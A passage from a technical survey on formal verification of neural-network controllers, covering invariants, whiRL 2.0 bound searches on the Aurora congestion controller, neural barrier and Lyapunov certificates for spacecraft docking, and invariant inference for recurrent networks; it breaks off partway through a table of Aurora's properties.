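Some safe systems with a ReLU policy and a piecewise-linear environment have no invariant made of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, a form that solvers can handle. If every safe system of this kind had one, a program could list all such conditions and test each with the three queries, while also running bounded checks with larger and larger k. It would eventually find an invariant if the system were safe, or a violation if it were unsafe. The program would then decide safety for every system of this kind, which is impossible. Practical methods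 therefore look for an invariant of a particular shape and sometimes fail.

### whiRL 2.0's search for a bound

In whiRL 2.0, the user states an output condition, such as "the sending rate falls", and marks the inputs or outputs whose bounds may change. The tool then searches for the bound at which the query switches between SAT and UNSAT. Widening a range can only add solutions, so a query that is SAT for one range is also SAT for every wider one. The result therefore switches only once, and a binary search can find that point with one solver call per step.

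Amir and colleagues used this to study a fault in Aurora. The controller should never lower its rate under excellent network conditions, but Eliyahu and colleagues had found that it sometimes does. The new question was how large such a wrongful decrease can be. For a small number ε chosen by the user, conditions are excellent if all ten entries in Aurora's history meet these limits:

- The latency gradient, which measures how fast delay is changing, is between −ε and ε.
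- The latency ratio, which compares the delay with the lowest seen so far, is between 1 and 1 + ε.
- The sending ratio, the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive, is exactly 1.

The search keeps these inputs fixed and varies a limit on the output. Suppose the most negative output possible under these conditions is −3.3, and the search starts with the interval from −16 to 0. Each query looks for an input whose output is at or below the tested limit:

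| Limit tested | Answer | Remaining interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −8 | UNSAT | −8 to 0 |
| −4 | UNSAT | −4 to 0 |
| −2 | SAT | −4 to −2 |
| −3 | SAT | −4 to −3 |
| −3.5 | UNSAT | −3.5 to −3 |

After five queries, the solver has proved that the output always stays above −3.5. Nine more would narrow the interval to less than 0.001. The published algorithm never checks that its starting value is low enough. If the true minimum were −20, every query would return SAT and the search would give a false bound of −16, so an extra query at the start is worth running to rule this out.

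The second application concerns the opposite fault, in which Aurora fails to slow down despite heavy packet loss. The latency limits stay the same, but the sending ratios can now be anywhere between a lower bound L and a user-chosen upper bound P. Low delay and heavy loss occur together on links with small buffers, which drop packets as soon as the sender exceeds the link's capacity because the packets have nowhere to queue. whiRL 2.0 searches for a value of L that makes the query "the output is zero or positive" UNSAT, which means that Aurora always lowers its rate when latency is within the limits and all ten sending ratios are between L and P.

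Both searches took a few seconds. Amir and colleagues describe the procedures but do not give the resulting numbers. The search for L stops once the remaining interval is no wider than 1, which is rather coarse for small ratios. If delay plays no part, a sending ratio of 2 means half the packets are lost, and a ratio of 3 means two thirds are.

The more interesting result came from comparing controllers. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same average reward as the original. In some versions, the faults depended only on how much the sending ratios varied. Every counterexample for these versions had a highest ratio at least twice the lowest. In others, the absolute values mattered. These versions always lowered the rate as long as every ratio stayed at or below some value M, but not if the ratios could go slightly higher. (As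 published, this range starts at 1, so it also includes histories without any loss, in which lowering the rate would be wrong.)

Suppose M is 12 and the recent ratios all lie between 13 and 15. A version sensitive to variation slows down, while one sensitive to absolute values may not. If the ratios swing between 3 and 9, the reverse happens. The average reward on the training data didn't reveal this difference, so a designer who chose between these controllers by reward alone would not know which fault the chosen one had.

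### Are these bounds really invariants?

Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a division of all states into two sets, where the first contains every initial state, the second contains every bad state, and no transition leads from the first to the second. This is equivalent to the three requirements above. However, their two searches never use T. Each query contains one copy of Aurora and a description of its input, so the answer concerns a single decision.

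Such a fact still holds at every step of every run. "If conditions are excellent, the output is above −3.5" is true in every state, so no transition can lead to a state where it is false, which makes it a trivial inductive invariant. All of Aurora's invariants are trivial in this way, because an invariant must include every initial state and every state of Aurora is initial. The input regions in the two searches are not invariants. After a history of heavy loss, Aurora lowers its rate, the loss may stop, and the next state is then outside the region.

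Facts about one decision don't depend on a model of the environment, so an error in T can't invalidate them. But they also can't take into account that some states are unreachable. In the water tank, "at most 0.5 remains after draining" follows from the policy alone. Deriving the invariant x ≤ 0.9, which shows that the tank can't reach higher levels, also requires T, which limits the inflow to 0.4.

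This combination often fails for larger systems. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) tried it as a baseline in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*. They computed, from the network alone, the range of each observation for which it could pick a given action, then used those ranges in place of the network. Every attempt timed out or was inconclusive. Such ranges can be too broad. Suppose a cruise controller accelerates at low speed when the car ahead is 10 metres away, and at high speed when the gap is 50 metres. Separate ranges for gap and speed then also allow it to accelerate at high speed with a gap of 10 metres, which the real controller would never do.

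### Growing a set of states until it stops

The main method of Bacci and colleagues analyzes the network and the environment together. It computes a set of possible states for each step, starting from the initial states X₀, and stops when some set Xₖ lies within the union of the earlier ones. No transition can then leave that union, so if the union contains no bad state, it is an inductive invariant.

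This is the stopping rule that Akintunde and colleagues had proposed, but applied to cruder sets, which can stop growing even when the exact sets never do. In the tank with x′ = x/2 + d, for example, the maximum level never quite reaches 0.8. If the verifier rounds each maximum up to the next multiple of 0.1, it replaces the fifth, 0.75, with 0.8. The next maximum is 0.8/2 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the set stops growing.

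Bacci and colleagues make their sets cruder by leaving out some quantities. The user supplies a template, which is a list of linear expressions such as x or x − y. For each expression, a mixed-integer program finds the largest value it can have after one step, and these maximum values define the next set. In their cruise control task, the state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, and the rear car must never reach the front one. They tried three templates:

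- Separate ranges for each variable lose track of the gap between the cars, so the computed set includes crashes.
- Octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables, keep track of the gap. But they also keep track of each car's position, which increases for as long as the cars drive, so the sets never stop growing.
- A template designed for the task limits the gap and the difference in speed but leaves the positions free. It avoids the crash states and settles.

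The policies all had two hidden layers, of 32 ReLUs each for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other tasks. The table lists how many of them the method proved safe within 300 seconds, with averages over the successful proofs:

| Task | State variables | Template | Proved safe | Steps until the sets settled | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Separate ranges | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 seconds |
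| Cruise control | 6 | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 seconds |
| Cruise control with sensor error | 6 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 seconds |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 seconds | 4 | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 seconds |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 seconds | 4 | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 seconds |

In the cart-pole task, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The method covered hundreds of steps of the cruise control system, far more than whiRL's unrolled queries did, because each program contains only one copy of the policy. A failed proof does not show that a policy is unsafe, because an over-approximated set may include bad states that the system never reaches, and some attempts run out of time. Bacci and colleagues take the drop from 20 to 5 as evidence that most policies became unsafe once the sensors had small errors, but their method cannot establish that.

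### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Instead of choosing a template, a designer can train a second neural network to describe the invariant. This network, V, takes a state as input and outputs a number. V is a barrier certificate if there are two thresholds, β < α, such that:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α for every bad state;
- if V(x) ≤ β and T(x, x′), then V(x′) ≤ β.

The states with V(x) ≤ β then form an inductive invariant. The certificates in the previous section meet a stricter version of the third condition, because their value must never rise from one state to the next.

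*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* includes a theorem that a system is robustly safe exactly when it has a robust k-inductive barrier certificate. An ordinary barrier certificate exists for any safe system because V can be 0 for every state the system can reach and 1 for every other state. The theorem does not guarantee that a small ReLU network can represent such a function or that training will find it.

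Lyapunov functions serve a similar purpose for liveness. A Lyapunov function V is 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Requiring V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε per step guarantees that the system reaches the goal, because V is never negative and so can fall by ε only a finite number of times. Without a fixed minimum, V could keep falling and never reach 0, as V(x) = x does if x halves at every step.

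*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal et al.) combines a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate in a reach-while-avoid certificate, V. It keeps the barrier conditions for initial and bad states, and also requires V to fall by at least ε at every step from a non-goal state with V(x) ≤ β. A run from an initial state then avoids every bad state and reaches the goal within (β − m)/ε steps, where m is the lowest value V can take.

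The system x′ = ReLU(x − 1) is a small example. It starts between 0 and 1 and has to reach 0, which k-induction could not prove because the solver could start at any value of x. Let V(x) = x for positive x, V(0) = −1, β = 1 and ε = 1. From any x above 0 and up to 1, the next state is 0, so V drops from x to −1, a decrease of more than 1. The bound on the number of steps is (1 − (−1))/1 = 2. The certificate succeeds because it only has to cover states with V(x) ≤ 1, which excludes larger starting values.

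The jump at 0 is essential because with V(0) = 0, a step from 0.001 to 0 would lower V by only 0.001, and no fixed ε would work. A ReLU network is continuous and cannot produce this jump by itself, so Mandal's team wraps it in a filter, a simple rule that returns −10 for every goal state and 1.2 for every bad state. The network then only has to learn values for the remaining states, and the condition on bad states holds automatically.

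### Training, checking and adding counterexamples

The team trains the policy and the certificate together in a loop:

1. Train an initial policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Adjust the policy and V on a set of sample states until both the initial-state condition and the falling condition hold for every sample.
3. Use Marabou to search the whole region for a state that violates either condition.
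4. If Marabou finds one, add states near it to the samples and return to step 2. If it finds none, the proof is complete.

In step 2, each violated condition adds to a loss that training pushes toward zero. For the falling condition, a sample contributes ReLU(δ + ε + V(x′) − V(x)), where δ is a small safety margin. A loss of zero shows only that the sampled states meet the conditions, so the solver still has to check them over the whole region. The team adds several states near each counterexample so that the networks don't learn to handle only that one point. Because the loop also changes the policy, the final proof applies to the retrained policy, not the one from step 1.

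### Docking a spacecraft

The team applied this loop to the spacecraft from the previous section, which has four state variables. The spacecraft starts at rest and must enter a 0.7-metre-wide square around its target without breaking a speed limit, which is 0.2 metres per second at the target and slightly higher further away. A state also counts as bad if the spacecraft is more than a metre outside the starting region.

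Simulations suggested that unrolling would not work, because docking took at least 50 steps on average for every network size in the reported tests. The final policy had two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, so 50 copies would contain 2,000 ReLUs. A query about a single step needs one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, for V(x) and V(x′). The certificate had two hidden layers of 30 ReLUs each, so the three copies contain 160 ReLUs in total.

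The speed limit involves square roots, which Marabou can't handle. Mandal and colleagues replaced each one with piecewise-linear bounds, as they explain in their companion paper. For the lower bound, they project the velocity onto many directions and take the largest result, which is never more than the true speed. With the 400 directions they used, this bound is at most about 0.003% too low, so they can scale it up slightly to get an upper bound.

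They ran each configuration five times, with a limit of 12 hours per run. The starting region is a square, and the table lists how far it extends from the target in each direction:

| Starting region | No filter | Filter | Filter and several stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| 2 metres | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| 3 metres | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 metres | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
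| 5 metres | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 11 metres | – | – | 5 of 5 |

The last column comes from splitting the task into stages, each with its own policy and certificate. To cover 11 metres, the team first trained a policy that docks from up to 3 metres away. The next policy starts from up to 5 metres away and only has to reach a state where the first certificate's value is at most β. Three more policies extend the range to 7, 9 and 11 metres in the same way. A simple rule decides which of the five policies is in control. The whole sequence took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of the five runs at each stage.

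The certificates prove that the spacecraft docks and that it obeys the speed limit on the way. This is a stronger result than the k-induction proof for the same task, which showed only that the distance must fall at some point. However, the certificates cover a smaller range of starting states. The k-induction checks covered positions up to 25 metres away with the spacecraft already moving, and in the original benchmark the spacecraft starts up to 150 metres away.

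The certificates also guarantee only a loose limit on how long the spacecraft takes to dock. The team used β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, so if V never drops below the filter's −10, the limit is (1 + 10)/10⁻⁷, or 110 million steps. A larger ε would lower this limit but make the falling condition harder to satisfy.

An attempt to prove docking without a certificate failed. The team divided the state space into a grid and used the solver to determine which cells could lead to which others. If no path through the grid looped or left the region, the spacecraft would have to dock. But loops appeared even with small cells, mainly where the spacecraft was almost stationary. A cell can lead back to itself if one of its states moves to another state in the same cell, even if no real run stays there forever. A certificate avoids this problem because it can measure progress within a cell.

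### Certificates since 2025

Most of the certified systems are still small. The docking policy and certificate have about 1,700 parameters per stage and four state variables. The cersyve tasks in the 2025 verification competition are of similar size.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) designs a controller for a system with three state variables, in which a magnet holds an iron ball in the air. dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, confirmed that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the chosen region. A separate numerical calculation indicated that the controller works from a larger set of starting states than the proof guarantees.

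*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a branch-and-bound verifier on a GPU to check certificates for six systems subject to disturbances. The verifier is much faster than earlier approaches, but its running time still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

The form of the certificate can also make checking slow. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with systems that move continuously instead of in steps. To prove safety, the verifier has to show that the system never crosses the boundary of the safe set. A ReLU certificate consists of many linear pieces and has no derivative where they meet, so the usual conditions don't apply there. An earlier method handled this by listing every combination of pieces that meet at the boundary, which was its slowest step.

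One way to handle more variables is to use a system's structure, and *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) develops certificates for systems made of connected parts. Another is to accept weaker evidence. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) also studies spacecraft docking, first with six state variables and then with 13 to include the spacecraft's rotation. It trains a network to estimate which states allow the spacecraft to dock safely, and compares the six-variable version with a solution computed on a grid. Close agreement suggests that the network has learned the right function but, unlike a solver's UNSAT answer, does not rule out errors between the grid points.

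## Recurrent networks: unrolling and time-dependent invariants

The policies in the previous sections keep no information between decisions. Aurora can use ten past observations only because the surrounding software gives it all ten every time. A recurrent neural network (RNN) has its own memory, because it uses some of the values computed at one step in its calculation at the next. Designers use RNNs for speech and other sequences, and for agents that observe only part of their environment at any moment.

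### Memory units

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, describe an RNN as a feedforward network with added memory units. A memory unit stores the value of one neuron. At the next step, the network multiplies the stored value by a weight and adds it to the weighted sums of neurons in the same layer. All memory units start at 0. The smallest example in the paper has one input x, one ReLU neuron v and one memory unit m:

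v = ReLU(m + x), and v becomes the next m.

The network's output is v. Here is a run of four steps:

| Step | Input x | Memory m | Output v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

An input of −1 produces 1 at step 3, but it would have produced 0 at step 1.

An RNN's memory is a state, and the network moves from one state to the next much as a policy in a loop does. A feedforward policy's next input comes from the environment, so the user has to model the environment in T and may get it wrong. But the RNN computes the next value of its own memory, so the verifier can read the exact update rule off the weights. The memory also starts at a single known value, whereas Aurora may start in any state. When an RNN acts as a policy, the full state consists of the environment's state and the memory, and only the environment needs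 a model.

### Unrolling a recurrent agent

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) unrolls a recurrent agent into a feedforward network with one hidden layer per time step. The connections that carried values into memory now carry them into the next layer. The unrolled network gives exactly the same output as the RNN for every input sequence of the chosen length. Their tool, RNSVerify, then encodes the network and the environment as a mixed-integer program, as some of the same researchers had done for feedforward agents the year before.

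An observation for step 5 isn't used until after the first four layers, and RNSVerify has two methods for carrying it forward. With "input on start", the first layer multiplies every observation by the weights immediately, and later layers pass the results along. With "input on demand", the layers pass along the raw observation, and the weights are applied at the step that uses it. The test agent had two inputs and 16 hidden units, so each observation carried forward takes up 16 neurons with the first method and two with the second.

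The agent balanced a pendulum by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum started upright or leaning right by up to π/64, and was either still or moving right. The queries tested whether it could lean more than ε to the left after n steps. At n = 8, input on start used 11,130 variables and took between 240 and 693 seconds, while input on demand used 4,970 variables and took about 0.7 seconds. For n = 3 and ε = π/70, the tool found a run in which the pendulum starts upright and motionless, and the agent pushes it left three times in a row until it leans by 0.046.

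RNSVerify's queries grow faster than whiRL's because each action depends on all the observations so far. For an eight-step query, the tool adds an unrolled network of length 8 for the last action, one of length 7 for the action before it, and so on. The query therefore contains 36 copies of the hidden layer instead of eight.

### A bound that rises with time

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies with what they call a snapshot network. It has almost the same size as the RNN and represents one moment in a run, without fixing which one. They build the query as follows:

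1. Turn each memory unit into an ordinary input, so that the solver chooses its value.
2. Add an input t for the time step, with 1 ≤ t ≤ T, where T is the number of steps to check.
3. Limit the memory inputs by a condition that depends on t.
4. Keep the original constraints on the inputs and the output.

The condition in step 3 must allow every value the memory can have at time t. The query then over-approximates the RNN, so an UNSAT answer also holds for the RNN, but a SAT answer may be spurious.

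Suppose the inputs of the one-neuron example lie between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. No constant limit on the memory is an inductive invariant here, because a memory of c and an input of 3 lead to a memory of c + 3. But m ≤ 3(t − 1) works. At t = 1 the memory is 0, as the condition requires. If the condition holds at time t, the neuron's value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is exactly the limit for the memory at time t + 1. The solver confirms this by finding no solution to the query

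∃ m, x, t : −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 ∧ t ≥ 1 ∧ m ≤ 3(t − 1) ∧ v > 3t.

The condition then serves as an assumption in the query about the output:

∃ m, x, t : −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 ∧ 1 ≤ t ≤ 5 ∧ m ≤ 3(t − 1) ∧ v ≥ 16.

The output is at most 3t, and therefore at most 15, so this query is UNSAT too. The bound is tight, since five inputs of 3 produce an output of 15.

Each query contains one ReLU and would still contain only one if T were 180, whereas the unrolled network would contain 180 ReLUs. However, the proof covers only T steps. The property fails at the sixth step, where the output can be 18.

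The method also accepts input bounds that change linearly with time, such as 4t ≤ x ≤ 5t, and output conditions that apply at a particular step.

### Finding the slopes

RnnVerify, the tool that Jacoby and colleagues built on top of Marabou, looks for conditions of the form a(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ b(t − 1). With a single memory unit, a binary search can find the upper slope b. If the network's update breaks the bound, the slope is too small. If the update preserves the bound but the query about the output is SAT, the slope is too large. Here is the search for the one-neuron example, starting with slopes between −16 and 16:

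| Slope tried | Does the update preserve the bound? | Highest output allowed at step 5 | Remaining slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | – | 0 to 16 |
| 8 | Yes | 35 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | Yes | 19 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | No | – | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | Yes | 15 | search ends |

When several memory units share a layer, changing one slope can invalidate another. Consider two neurons with memories p and q, in an example adapted from the paper:

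v = ReLU(p + q − x) and w = ReLU(q − p + x),

where v becomes the next p, w becomes the next q, and x again lies between −3 and 3. Suppose the first attempt is p ≤ 8(t − 1) and q ≤ 0. The bound on p passes, because 8(t − 1) + 3 is less than 8t. The bound on q fails, because w can be 3 at the first step. Raising q's slope to 3 repairs it. But now v can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 at step 3, and p's bound allows only 24. For three steps, p needs a slope of 9.

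RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer solver to find all the slopes in a layer at once. The program requires every bound to hold at every step up to T and minimizes the total gap between upper and lower slopes. The solver either returns valid slopes or proves that no linear bounds of this form exist. If the resulting bounds are too weak to prove the property, RnnVerify adds constraints that force tighter slopes and tries again. For a network with several recurrent layers, it handles them in order, using the bounds already proved for earlier layers.

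This program includes all T time steps, but only for one layer at a time. Jacoby and colleagues report that it was never the bottleneck. They also tried adjusting one slope at a time without a mixed-integer solver, which needed less computation per attempt but more attempts.

### Results for speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to recognize which of 20 people is speaking. Each had about 220 neurons: 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers with two to eight memory units each, five ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs, and 20 outputs. The network receives the same 40 numbers at every step, and an attacker may change each number by up to 0.01 at each step. The network is robust if the second most likely speaker does not overtake the most likely one at step T. Checking all six networks on 25 inputs for every T from 2 to 20 required 2,850 queries.

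RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of 5.39 seconds and an average of 48.67 seconds. The slowest took 5,701 seconds. The other 931 results are inconclusive, since either a real fault in the network or bounds that are too loose could have caused them. Checking whether the bounds were invariants took 85% of the running time.

On a smaller network that both tools could read, RnnVerify and RNSVerify proved every property tested, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with T. On a separate query with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds and RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

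The success rate on the six larger networks varied widely. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs RnnVerify proved robust at selected values of T, and the total out of 475 for all values from 2 to 20:

| Memory units | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 6 | T = 10 | T = 20 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2, then 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
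| 4, then 2 | 25 | 25 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4, then 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline over time to the linear bounds, which keep rising while the neurons' real values typically level off. For example, the neuron v = ReLU(m/2 + x) with inputs up to 3 can have a memory of 3 at the second step, so the slope b must be at least 3. At step 20 the bound then allows a memory of 57, although the real memory never reaches 6. The constant bound m ≤ 6 would be an inductive invariant for runs of any length, but it does not fit the form b(t − 1).

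The number of memory units seems to matter at least as much. Nearly half of the proofs come from the two networks with only two units per recurrent layer, and the network with eight units in one layer fails on most inputs from the third step. One likely reason is that separate bounds allow all the memory units to be at their limits at the same time. In the two-neuron example, the bounds allow v to reach 27 at step 3, but its true maximum is 9.

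### Gated networks

Many practical recurrent networks are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which RnnVerify does not handle. An LSTM carries two sets of values from step to step, a cell state c and a hidden state h, and updates them as follows:

c′ = σ(f)·c + σ(i)·tanh(g)

h′ = σ(o)·tanh(c′)

Here f, i, g and o are weighted sums of the current input and the previous h, plus a bias. The function σ outputs a number between 0 and 1, so σ(f) sets how much of the old cell state to keep, σ(i) how much new information to add, and σ(o) how much of the result to pass on. These formulas multiply variables together and use smooth nonlinear functions such as σ, so they are not piecewise linear.

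*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) encloses each of these products between two planes. Its verifier, Prover, samples points on the curved surface and uses linear programming to find the closest plane below all of them. The surface may still dip below the plane between the sampled points, so Prover calculates the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. It finds the plane above the surface in the same way.

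Using the closest plane for each product doesn't always give the tightest bound on the property, so Prover computes several valid planes and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that does. In a small example with one LSTM cell, the difference between two outputs has to stay positive. The closest planes give a lower bound of −0.11, which is too loose to prove this, but the optimized mixture proves it. Ryou and colleagues used Prover to certify speech classifiers, including the steps that turn raw audio into the network's input.

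Prover passes its bounds from one time step to the next, so errors can build up. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) uses tighter bounds to reduce the error in each LSTM product. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026), Lin and Hong instead split a neuron's range into cases, which makes a ReLU exact and allows tighter bounds on smooth activations. Splitting at every step would create too many cases, so they estimate how much each hidden state contributes to the result and split only at the most important steps. Their method proved more inputs robust than the same bounds did without splitting.

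Star sets keep more of the relation between time steps. A star set consists of all points c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the coefficients a₁ to aₘ satisfy certain conditions. *NNV* (2020) uses them because a layer's weighted sums only change the centre and the directions, and restricting the set to one side of a ReLU only adds a condition on the coefficients. In an RNN, the coefficients can stand for the inputs at earlier steps, so the set preserves how the memory depends on them. The exact version still splits a set at every undecided ReLU, as NNV did in the TORA comparison. Tran and colleagues applied star sets to recurrent networks in 2023, and *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) uses them for LSTMs.

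Khmelnitsky and colleagues instead replaced the network with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects it. An algorithm learns the automaton by querying the RNN, and a model checker then searches the automaton for violations. Running a suspected violation through the RNN shows whether it is real. But the automaton may differ from the RNN on sequences the algorithm never tried. Ryou and colleagues point out that the guarantee is therefore only statistical.

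### Recurrent agents since 2023

Most of this work concerns classifiers rather than agents. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods mainly address robustness over a fixed horizon, although recurrent policies are common in reinforcement learning. It proposes probabilistic guarantees for these policies, partly because precise invariants are hard to compute and often too conservative.

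Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, removed the repeated copies from RNSVerify's encoding. Each step of their mixed-integer program refers to the previous step's memory instead of recalculating it from the beginning. An eight-step query therefore needs eight copies of a recurrent layer rather than 36.

They also gave a method for safety properties over runs of any length. It computes every action the agent could take while the system is safe, whatever the memory contains, and checks that none of these actions can lead out of the safe states. As written, the check combines every safe state with every such action, even those the agent would never take in that state. For example, the water tank's level always stays at or below 0.9, but the method would combine a level of 0.9 with draining nothing, which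 the policy does only when the level is at most 0.5. The next level could then be 1.3, and the proof fails. The paper is a short abstract without experiments.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, tested the encoding and added a faster first stage. This stage passes a range for each variable from step to step. It often gives loose results, as in their example of a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and the update

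z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z).

The ranges allow z to rise by 1 at every step, but z stays at 0 because the first ReLU's output is never larger than the second's. The ranges still determine whether some ReLUs are active or inactive before the mixed-integer solver starts. For example, the second ReLU is always active because x₁ + x₂ is never negative.

They compared three methods on a simulated lunar lander with unpredictable wind, controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The queries asked whether the lander's tilt stays below π/30 at step t:

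| t | RNSVerify's method | 2023 encoding | 2023 encoding with ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 seconds | 6 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 414 seconds | 26 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 8,649 seconds | 78 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 6 | over 10,000 seconds | 93 seconds | 73 seconds |
| 10 | over 10,000 seconds | 1,392 seconds | 396 seconds |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain from the ranges as around an order of magnitude at longer horizons. At ten steps, it was about fourfold for the three tilt limits they tested.

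For runs of any length, they look for an invariant over the environment's state and the memory together. One method expands the set of reachable states until it stops growing, as in the previous section. The other checks that the property holds t steps after every possible combination of state and memory, and also during the first t steps from the real initial states. If both checks pass, the property always holds, because every later state lies t steps after some other state. This resembles the early form of k-induction that does not assume the preceding states are safe.

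In a cart-pole task, these methods proved in about ten seconds that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole's angle within π/40, or 4.5 degrees, forever. The proof applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, the tool proved the same limit in 41 seconds but timed out on the looser limit of π/30, even though the tighter limit implies it.

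The 2025 framework could in principle include LSTMs and state-space models such as Mamba, but all its experiments use plain recurrent networks. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) also works with recurrent networks in a loop. It represents the reachable states as hybrid zonotopes, which are sets defined by both binary and continuous variables and can therefore record which ReLUs are active.

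### Undecidability

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for any fixed number of steps but undecidable for runs of unbounded length. The undecidability already follows from the 2020 result for feedforward agents, which are a special case of their model. However, a network with memory can simulate a computer without using an environment.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, show this for state-space models, an alternative to the transformers behind most language models. Each layer updates its memory h with the rule

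h′ = A(x)·h + b(x),

where the matrix A and the vector b may depend on the current input x. Alsmann and Lange ask whether any input sequence, of any length, makes the model accept. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether the model ever accepts a text that contains a forbidden symbol.

Alsmann and Lange's proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers with two counters that can each go up by 1, go down by 1 or be compared with 0. The halting problem for these machines is also undecidable. For any such machine, Alsmann and Lange build a model whose input is a claimed record of the machine's run. The model's memory tracks the counters by adding and subtracting 1, and its feedforward parts check that every step in the record is legal. The model accepts only a correct record that ends in the halting state, so an accepted input exists exactly when the machine halts.

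The problem becomes decidable if the input length has a fixed limit. It is then NP-complete, like verifying a single feedforward network, provided the length counts towards the size of the problem. It also becomes decidable if the model stores every number with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, because the memory then has finitely many possible states. If such a model accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model and the number of bits. A bounded check up to that length would therefore be a complete proof, but the length is far beyond any horizon that a solver has reached. The problem is undecidable again if the number of bits may grow with the input length, even logarithmically.

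## Aurora: verifying a learned congestion controller

Jay, Rotman and colleagues introduced Aurora in 2019 as a learned alternative to hand-written rules for congestion control. Michael Schapira, one of its designers, later worked on both versions of whiRL. Published results from whiRL, whiRL 2.0 and Reinfier conflict on two of Aurora's four basic properties.

### What Aurora measures

After each choice of sending rate, Aurora records three statistics. Its 30 inputs are the last ten values of each:

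| Statistic | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latency gradient | How fast packet delay is changing | 0.01 if the delay grows by 10 milliseconds per second |
| Latency ratio | Average delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far | 1.01 if the delay is 50.5 milliseconds and the lowest was 50 |
| Sending ratio | Packets sent divided by packets that arrive | 2 if half the packets are lost |

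The two ratios are never below 1. The sign of the single output sets the direction of the rate change.

The original network used the hyperbolic tangent activation function, a smooth curve that Marabou could not handle. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which earned a similar reward. Their results therefore apply to the ReLU version. They stress that longer training, different data or a hand-written rule that overrides the network might remove the faults they found. whiRL could include such a rule in T, but they verified the network without one.

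According to Eliyahu and colleagues, the network's output also determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry of the history. But none of the three statistics is a sending rate, so the output does not restrict the next state. The solver can therefore pick any series of network conditions the query allows, including losses that Aurora's actions would have prevented.

### Excellent and poor conditions

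Conditions count as excellent if all ten entries in the history have a latency gradient between −0.01 and 0.01, a latency ratio between 1 and 1.01, and a sending ratio of exactly 1. Poor conditions, which describe a link with a small buffer, have the same latency limits, but every sending ratio is at least 2.

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties:

| Property | Conditions | What would violate it |
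| --- | --- | --- |
| No freezing | Excellent | The rate stays the same forever |
| Eventual increase | Excellent | The rate never rises |
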